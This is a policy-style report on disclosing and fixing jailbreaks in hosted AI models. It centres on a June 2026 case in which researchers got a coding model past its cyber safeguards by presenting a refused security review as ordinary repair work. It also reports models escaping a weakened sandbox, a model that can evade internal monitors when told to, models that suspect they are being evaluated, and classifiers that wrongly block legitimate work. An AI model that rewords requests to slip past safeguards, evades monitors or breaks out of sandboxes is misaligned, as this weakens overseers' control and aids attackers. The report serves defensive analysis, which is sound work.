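Part of a software embargo is meant to give users time to install the patch. Anthropic, for example, generally waits another 30 days after a patch comes out before publishing full technical details. There is little need for this delay with a hosted model, because a change to its classifiers reaches all its users at once.

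Jailbreaks are harder to handle because it is difficult to tell when one is fixed. Suppose the developer adjusts a classifier, and the finder's technique then fails in all 300 new attempts. By the Wilson formula, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.3%, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A small change of wording may also get past a classifier that blocks the original prompt. If publication had to wait until the developer was certain the jailbreak was fixed, the embargo would never end.

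It therefore makes sense to set separate dates for the existence of the jailbreak and for the method. The finder could announce that it exists about 30 days after reporting it, whether or not the developer has finished the repair. The announcement can give:

- the model, its version and the date of the report
- the general kind of harm and the severity grade
- the success rate and number of attempts, before and after any change
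- how long the developer took to reply and to act.

This would put some pressure on a slow developer without giving attackers instructions. Attackers would still learn that an attack is possible, so the finder should wait longer if the technique is easy to guess from the description.

The method should stay private until it fails in repeated tests, including tests with prompts the developer hasn't seen, and until other affected developers have had time to respond. Even then, a description of the general weakness is usually enough for researchers. Working prompts help attackers more than researchers, particularly against older models and open-weight ones that will never be repaired. Publications should never include the model's answers about biological or chemical weapons.

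If attackers are already using the jailbreak, waiting 30 days makes little sense. Potential victims need a warning within days that tells them what signs of the attack to look for, but they seldom need the prompt itself.

For the Larch Code jailbreak that led to a zero-day in a mail server, the announcement might read: "In November a tester got Larch Code 4.2 to find and exploit a serious software flaw despite its safeguards. After the developer changed the safeguards, ten further attempts failed." It leaves out the mail server's name because that flaw has its own embargo, which should last until the maker releases a patch. It also avoids the word "fixed" because ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%. The tester could manage only ten attempts, since each takes two days of skilled prompting.

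## Fixing a model that the developer still hosts

The fastest changes to a hosted model restrict what people can do with it without changing its abilities. Slower changes are more selective, but even retraining the weights rarely guarantees that an ability is gone. Developers therefore often start with a broad restriction and replace it with a narrower one a few weeks later.

### Tools and accounts

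The quickest repair is to remove a tool or narrow a network permission. Suppose somebody has jailbroken Larch Code, the fictional programming assistant, and is using it to attack mail servers from a sandbox on the developer's own computers. The developer can block the sandbox from reaching outside addresses, which should take minutes to hours because it only requires changing a setting. But this also cuts off every user whose program needs the network, and the model can still write an exploit for somebody to run elsewhere. If the commands run on customers' machines, as they usually do, the developer has no such setting to change. A security flaw in the sandbox itself needs an ordinary software fix, like those OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in.

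A developer can also stop single tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and halts anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI may then ask a ChatGPT or Codex user to review the action before the task continues, but a task run through the API stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to, and a user who has jailbroken the model could presumably give it the same instruction.

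Blocking an account is about as fast, once the developer knows which account to block. The developer has to search its records for other people using the reported technique, so it needs to have kept those records. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days in almost all cases, partly to catch new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests. Ordinary users therefore lose some privacy. AWS (2026) reports that a scheme it built with Anthropic will let eligible customers keep such data in a cloud environment they control.

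Blocking an account doesn't stop other people from using the jailbreak, or the same attacker from using it with a new account. Blocking is most useful against techniques that need thousands of failed attempts, since these are easy to detect. As a milder option, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

### How classifiers work and how long they take to change

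Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a two-stage cyber classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that a probe screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The combined results of both stages determine whether the conversation is blocked.

The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the model computes internally while it reads and writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that guards an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The probe multiplies each internal number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a running score for how harmful the exchange appears. In training, the researchers averaged this score over 16 tokens (short pieces of text) so that one odd word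 would not get a whole answer flagged. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the internal numbers.

In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. For these, the final score was:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second-stage score

The second stage checks an answer together with the request that led to it. Anthropic's previous system checked them separately, and attackers had found ways to make each look harmless by itself.

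A developer can make a classifier stricter within hours by lowering the score at which it blocks. Teaching it a new distinction takes longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block. Staff consulted experts and rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it. This took several weeks and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, although professional research in fields such as virology stayed blocked. After Amazon's report on Fable 5, Anthropic built a cyber classifier in 18 days or less.

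Developers can respond faster to a single jailbreak. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model generate many variations on a few observed jailbreaks, then trained a classifier on the results. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, their best method cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that developers can block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But the method was less effective against the altered versions, and an attacker who can study the new classifier may do better still.

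### Four categories and a safety margin

Before training a cyber classifier, a developer has to decide what it should block. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
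| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day, and its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission. A classifier can't determine either from the text of a request.

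Anthropic has already changed which security tasks it allows. With Fable 5.1, it lets anyone look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software reaches customers. Anthropic reasons that people searching compiled programs are more often attackers without access to the source, though it concedes that some have innocent reasons.

No classifier separates these categories perfectly, so Anthropic sets the threshold to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a harmful one is less likely to slip past. The margin also helps against weak jailbreaks, because a trick that shifts the classifier's judgement only slightly gets the attacker an answer from inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger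 for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, with this margin, less than 5% of sessions were interrupted on average at launch.

When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a small error rate can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose 100 of 10 million daily requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 99 attacks and about 50,000 harmless requests, so only about one block in 500 is correct. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.05% would still leave about 5,000 false blocks a day. A developer that closed an account after every block would mostly ban innocent people.

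Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop could come from a more accurate classifier or a smaller margin, and only attack tests on both versions can show which.

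### How well classifiers withstand attack

The published tests differ in subject, effort and what counts as success. In Cunningham and colleagues' test, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight target questions, each at least half as full as an unprotected model's. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field.

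| Model and testers | Effort | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, paid outside testers; no cyber questions | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts | One serious break, no universal jailbreak | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Fable 5, public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, none universal | SC Media |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI | 1,500 attacks on each | No universal jailbreak | *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* |
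| Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1, 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two questions | Anthropic |

These are good results, and not every leading model achieves them. FAR.AI's cheap attacks found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. On each of the other two models, the search cost more than $14,200 and found none.

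The Sonnet 4.5 result, one break in 198,000 attempts, is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. Anthropic's previous classifiers let through 13 serious breaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would expect about 3.7 breaks in the same number of attempts as the Sonnet 4.5 test, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system may well be more robust, but this result is not enough to establish that.

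The testers' skill probably matters more than the number of hours they spend. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also jailbroke Fable 5 within hours, although Anthropic stated three weeks after the launch that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it.

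Testers got partway through Fable 5.1's defences too. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, they got a working exploit after using a second, less capable model alongside Fable 5.1. Anthropic points out that the second model supplied the critical steps, and expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Running the same tasks with the weaker model alone would test this. If the weaker model failed, Fable 5.1 would have contributed something its safeguards should have withheld.

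Even a low success rate can let an attacker through after many attempts. If 1% of independent attempts get past the safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not quite independent. A classifier that recognises a technique may block every repetition of it, but an attacker who learns from each failure can improve the odds. Closing accounts after repeated suspicious failures makes a classifier more effective, because the attacker may not get 100 attempts. Testers in a bounty programme usually don't face that limit.

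### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When a classifier blocks a request, the developer can have a less capable model answer it. Fable 5.2 passes cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5. If the classifier and the fallback model are already in place, the developer can redirect another kind of request about as fast as it can adjust the classifier.

This is better for users than a refusal, because someone with a harmless question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. It also limits what an attacker gains from a request that the classifier catches. In Anthropic's cyber capability tests, its classifiers fired consistently, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

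Rerouting leaves the weaker model's abilities available, and that model's safeguards may be easier to break. In an automated test of mostly simple offensive tasks, attacks succeeded 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5, according to SC Media. Rerouting is therefore safe only if a jailbreak of the weaker model would do limited harm. It also doesn't stop a jailbreak that the classifier misses.

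Users need to know when the switch happens. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible. Hidden switching is a particular problem for anyone testing safeguards, who could attribute the weaker model's answers to the stronger one. A report on a model with a fallback should state which model gave each answer.

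### Limiting access to verified users

A classifier can't tell a hired penetration tester from an attacker, so developers check identity outside the conversation. Anthropic offers the same weights under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for everyone, with strong cyber and biology safeguards, and Mythos as the version for organisations that its verification programmes accept. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, then to defenders through its Daybreak programme.

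Asking users to state their purpose in the chat is a poor substitute for a verification programme, in which staff can check claims of authorisation before granting access. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts such claims, when it can't verify them, somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

Restricting a function to members of an existing access programme can be quick, but setting up a programme is slow. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said broader access would come "soon". At the beginning of September, applicants to its Cyber Verification Program still could not use Mythos 5.1 for security work. Until a programme is ready, defenders lose the function along with attackers. After that, the burden falls mainly on independent researchers and small organisations that find it hard to prove who they are. Anthropic's Claude Security is a partial alternative that uses Mythos to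 scan code for flaws and is open to enterprise customers without separate verification.

Everyone who passes verification keeps access to the full capability. A dishonest employee or a thief with a verified customer's password can misuse it. Monitoring verified users therefore still matters, even though they face fewer blocks.

### Retraining the weights

The slowest repair is to change the model itself. A developer can train it on examples of jailbreak attempts paired with refusals, so that it declines even when the classifiers miss an attempt. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards, including this kind of training. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training.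 OpenAI keeps classifiers around Astra because it still failed to refuse some requests. OpenAI expected the safeguards at launch to inconvenience legitimate users more than it ultimately intends.

Training can change what a model tends to do without making it less capable. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The models also became better at finding software flaws. Mozilla, which uses them to check Firefox, says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results.

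Removing the ability itself is harder. "Unlearning" methods train a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) disrupted a small open model's internal processing of hazardous text. Its score on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only about one point.

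Later work suggests that much of the knowledge survives unlearning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the hazardous abilities by training unlearned models on just ten unrelated examples. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts targeted for unlearning. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on targeted facts left out of the retraining.

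Unlearning should last longer in a hosted model, because outsiders can't retrain it unless the developer sells that service. But the developer's own next round of training might accidentally restore the knowledge, so the developer should repeat the tests after every update. The multiple-choice results are also weak evidence about practical skill. After unlearning facts about attacks, a model may still be able to find mistakes in unfamiliar code. A developer could instead filter hazardous text out of its next model's training data, but that wouldn't fix the model already in use.

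### Checking that a fix works

To test a fix, testers should first repeat the reported prompt, then vary the wording, the language, the length of the conversation and the software under attack. They should keep some variants from the staff who build the fix, as Transluce does when it withholds prompts, because a classifier can learn the examples it was trained on without learning what they have in common. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, since a new model or classifier can make an old jailbreak work again.

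The number of attempts limits what a test with no successes can prove. If a technique fails in all of 300 independent tries, its true success rate could still plausibly be nearly 1%. At a true success rate of p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit of 1.3%. An attacker whose technique works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries without a success. Repeating one prompt 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent tests of a technique, because it mainly shows that the classifier recognises that prompt.

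Developers should test separately for false blocks, using ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system for a month without letting it block anything, and recorded which exchanges it would have refused. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for a system that Anthropic had described in 2025. Reviewers should then examine a sample of the flagged exchanges to see how many were harmless. For a cyber classifier, they should look separately at defensive work such as patching and incident response, because an average over all users can hide a high rate of false blocks among the few who do this work.

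Outsiders, ideally including the person who reported the problem, should repeat both tests. They need access to the system that the public uses. After the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying OpenAI's fix, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

After fixing a model by retraining, the developer should also compare the test results with its monitoring of real tasks over the following weeks, and keep any temporary restriction on tools until the two agree. This check is needed because a model may behave differently when it appears to be under test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

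## Withdrawing a model: the Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for everyone, the most drastic step a developer can take with a hosted model. The US government had just barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days because of a finding whose seriousness is still disputed.

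Anthropic had released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted organisations. Officials distrusted Anthropic before either release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use an earlier Mythos model. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls.

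| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon tells Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches both models off |
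| 14 June | More than 80 security executives and experts ask the government to lift the controls |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In an interview quoted by Willison (2026), she says Anthropic isn't paying her. In her account, which Willison also quotes, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts for testing the patches. A script that tests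 whether a patch works can resemble an exploit, because both try to trigger the flaw.

This was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because Fable 5 refused a task under one description and did much the same task under another. Anthropic itself calls this a bypass. Moussouris, however, considers it the model working as intended, and the blogger Zvi concludes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no jailbreak at all. The useful question is how much the jailbreak helped an attacker.

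Anthropic says Fable 5 provided nothing new in this case. It tested less capable models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Under the CJS scale that Anthropic proposed afterwards, a finding like this would get the lowest grade.

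This is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, and anybody with a copy of the report could repeat the test, but it is weaker evidence about the bypass. A demonstration on easy code shows only the minimum a technique can achieve, and the same rewording might also have worked on harder code, where only a Mythos-class model could find flaws. To rule that out, testers would have to try the technique on code whose flaws weaker models miss. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws Amazon reported.

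Anthropic's first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), was also incomplete. It was issued on the night of the shutdown and described "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but didn't mention the exploit code.

The government gave several reasons for acting. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited a warning from a partner that both sides trusted. According to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a person familiar with the matter said officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in a letter to the company of use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries, according to *US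 saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026). The government offered no public evidence with any of these explanations that the bypass had helped anyone carry out an attack.

### Who told whom

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding before it told the government, according to Herrera and Nolan and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, but neither account gives the date or form of the notice. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy brought up the finding during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials by Friday morning.

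Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to GeekWire, which gave it a strong financial reason to keep quiet and made its warning more credible. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration started early in the day and spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Sacks says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close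 to Anthropic denies that the company refused.

The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the concern. Anthropic had already read a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but says the government had given it only verbal evidence. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

Ninety minutes was enough time to switch the model off, and perhaps to make an existing classifier stricter, but not nearly enough to train a new classifier or for a neutral tester to check whether weaker models could do the same. Anthropic could therefore comply, but it had no fair chance to contest the finding. It had some warning from Amazon, though, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Zvi doesn't believe there was a jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. Offering to pause the model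 for a few days while somebody independent examined the report would probably have hurt the company much less than what followed.

### Export control as an off switch

Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the United States has no law designed for stopping an AI model that is already in use. The Commerce Department instead used export control, sending an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* explains that such a letter could also apply inside the country, because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The restriction therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

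Perez describes the legal basis as unstated, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two provisions in the text of the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. One concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies, a power the department had never used before, according to an expert Reuters consulted.

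The legal difficulty is that Fable 5's users receive its answers, not its weights or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it. Harvard Law Review suggests that the government might point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. It finds this argument unpersuasive, because the rules exempt compiled programs from the deemed-export provision even though people can reverse-engineer them. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order.

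Export control was also a poor fit for the technical problem. The bypass worked regardless of the user's nationality, and the order stopped misuse of Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't apply it selectively. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the order and left the technique open to every American. Mythos 5 users already had access to the cyber functions, so they didn't need the bypass.

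### The repair

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the answer may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It hasn't published the number of attempts behind the figure or a separate result for reworded versions, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks similar techniques.

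Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code in Anthropic's comparison. Someone who wanted only what Amazon obtained might still get it from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards block the request. The new classifier therefore matters mainly if the bypass could have let people apply Fable 5's greater skill to harder code than Amazon's demonstration involved.

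The tradeoff was more false blocks during routine programming and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints within days that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model wouldn't answer basic biology questions. The classifier targeted cyber requests, so it doesn't obviously explain the biology complaints. Fable 5 had blocked biology questions heavily since its launch.

Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's announcement is the only source for this assessment. Lutnick said, in a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. If CAISI did think so highly of the original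 safeguards, the long suspension is harder to justify, although strong safeguards can still have a gap.

### What the 19 days cost

Most users lost a model they had been able to use for three days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so people could go back to the one they had used the week before. But Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and some already relied on it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament quoted by Nolan, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it.

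The loss to defenders was probably more serious. American organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems went without it for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the United States and abroad. Attackers could keep using the tools they already had. Moussouris argued for lifting the controls because defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. The damage is hard to measure because nobody knows which flaws the defenders would have found in those two weeks.

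The order also damaged trust in American AI companies. French and British politicians took it as proof that a foreign government could cut off a technology their countries depend on. A Deutsche Bank strategist quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that lasting restrictions would be bad for US technology firms.

The suspension may also discourage people from reporting. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. At Amazon, according to Herrera and Nolan, employees joked that their company had "snitched". A finder who expects a report to shut down a partner's main product within two days has a reason to say nothing or keep the report vague.

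### The case for acting first

Officials had to decide before they knew the results of Anthropic's comparison. A credible tester had told them that a simple change of wording got past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, called the problem minor. Days earlier, according to The Hacker News, Anthropic researchers had written that one person with a Mythos-class model could turn a month's worth of software patches into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars.

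Suspending a model by mistake is also easier to undo than leaving it available by mistake. A developer can restore a hosted model in minutes, but an attacker who has obtained an exploit still has it after the developer repairs the safeguard. The easier a bypass is, the less time the developer has to investigate before other people find it. According to Fortune's account of her review, Moussouris called this bypass easy, although she thinks the model's value to defenders outweighs the risk.

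Suppose p is the probability that the bypass opens the model's most dangerous abilities, L is the harm if it does and the model stays online during the investigation, and C is the cost of switching the model off for the same period. Suspension is worthwhile if

p × L > C

If L is a hundred times C, a probability just above 1% is enough to justify withdrawal. Officials therefore had reason to act as long as they couldn't yet rule out that Amazon's finding was severe. C was also unusually low in June, because few organisations had built anything important on a three-day-old model. Waiting a month for better evidence would have made a withdrawal far more disruptive.

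This is a strong argument for a suspension of a few days. It weakens as evidence comes in, because p falls while the harm from the suspension keeps growing. Anthropic had already found by Friday night that other public models could discover the same flaws. A government tester with Amazon's report could probably have checked this by the middle of the next week, and also tried the technique on harder code. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Under that standard, no realistic test result would have allowed the model to return.

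### Narrower responses

Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online while patching it. The technique would then have remained usable for up to 18 days, although a stricter setting on the existing classifier might have blocked some attempts within hours. Staff could also have searched the stored Fable 5 data for anyone using the technique against a serious target. Keeping the model online would have been reasonable once an independent tester had confirmed that the bypass gave attackers little help, but doing so on the first night would have meant taking the developer's word for it.

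Restricting access by user made sense for Mythos 5, because Anthropic already knew which organisations had it. The Commerce Department eventually did this in a letter of 26 June, which, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed named organisations to use the model, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. If the department had sent that letter on 12 June, those defenders would have kept their access, and the department could still have left out any organisation it suspected of links to China. Checking the identity of everyone in Fable 5's huge public user base would have taken too long to help in an emergency.

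The third option was to switch off only the cyber functions, using the existing fallback to Opus 4.8. But the reported request looked like ordinary debugging, so a block on obvious security questions would have missed it. Anthropic would have had to send nearly all programming work to Opus 4.8. Programmers would have had a weaker assistant for a while, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. Recognising that a request involves code is also much easier than judging whether the user means harm, though some disguised requests would still have got through.

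For the first few days, the best response was probably to reroute programming work in Fable 5 and leave Mythos 5 available to a short list of vetted organisations. That would have closed most of the reported route with much less disruption. A total shutdown would have been the right fallback if Anthropic had refused, or if tests on harder code had produced something that weaker models couldn't match.

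### No agreed process

Nobody had settled in advance who would test a disputed finding, or how long the developer would have to respond. It also isn't clear whether the government had approved the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had not objected, while a person close to the company told Reuters that they had approved it. Officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour Executive Order 14409, but the order was ten days old, and its voluntary scheme for testing models before release apparently wasn't running yet, according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

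The decision to suspend the model received little formal review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. He also said the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's function.

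Perez finds the return better organised than the shutdown because the government restored access in stages and based on evidence, which existing rules on stopping AI systems barely cover. But the stages were improvised, and on 27 June Axios could not establish how Anthropic had addressed the concerns.

Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will assign staff to work with government testers, notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and give them new safeguards to test. It has also offered computing power for government research, help with a voluntary industry standard, and a team that watches its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

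These promises should make it easier to have a neutral test ready before the next dispute, but they don't bind the government. Anthropic's list doesn't require the government to put its evidence in writing or give a developer time to reply, and in the letter of 26 June Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again.

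## Mitigation after model weights have been released

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and bring it back 19 days later because the weights had stayed on computers under its control. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this. If someone reports a dangerous capability, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and the people most likely to misuse the old version have the most reason to keep it.

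### Why nobody can force an update

Model weights don't check for updates by themselves, as many ordinary programs do. They work just as well on a machine with no internet connection, and nobody keeps a list of who has them. People may also be free to change them. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets users modify the model and pass it on, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Altered copies can circulate under other names, so a warning about K3.1 Pro may never reach the people who run them.

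The developer also loses most of its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all depend on controlling access to the model, so nobody can apply them to every copy. Refusal training stays in the weights, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily with further training. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused the institute's test tasks, but this barely slowed the testers.

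A jailbreak of an open-weight model is seldom urgent, because anyone determined to misuse the model can remove its refusals altogether. Findings about what the model can do, or tends to do, matter more. The value of a corrected version depends on who is harmed. If a model obeys instructions planted in web pages and sends its user's files to a stranger, the user is the victim and will want the corrected version. If the model can break into mail servers, the victims are other people, and an attacker will not want the corrected version.

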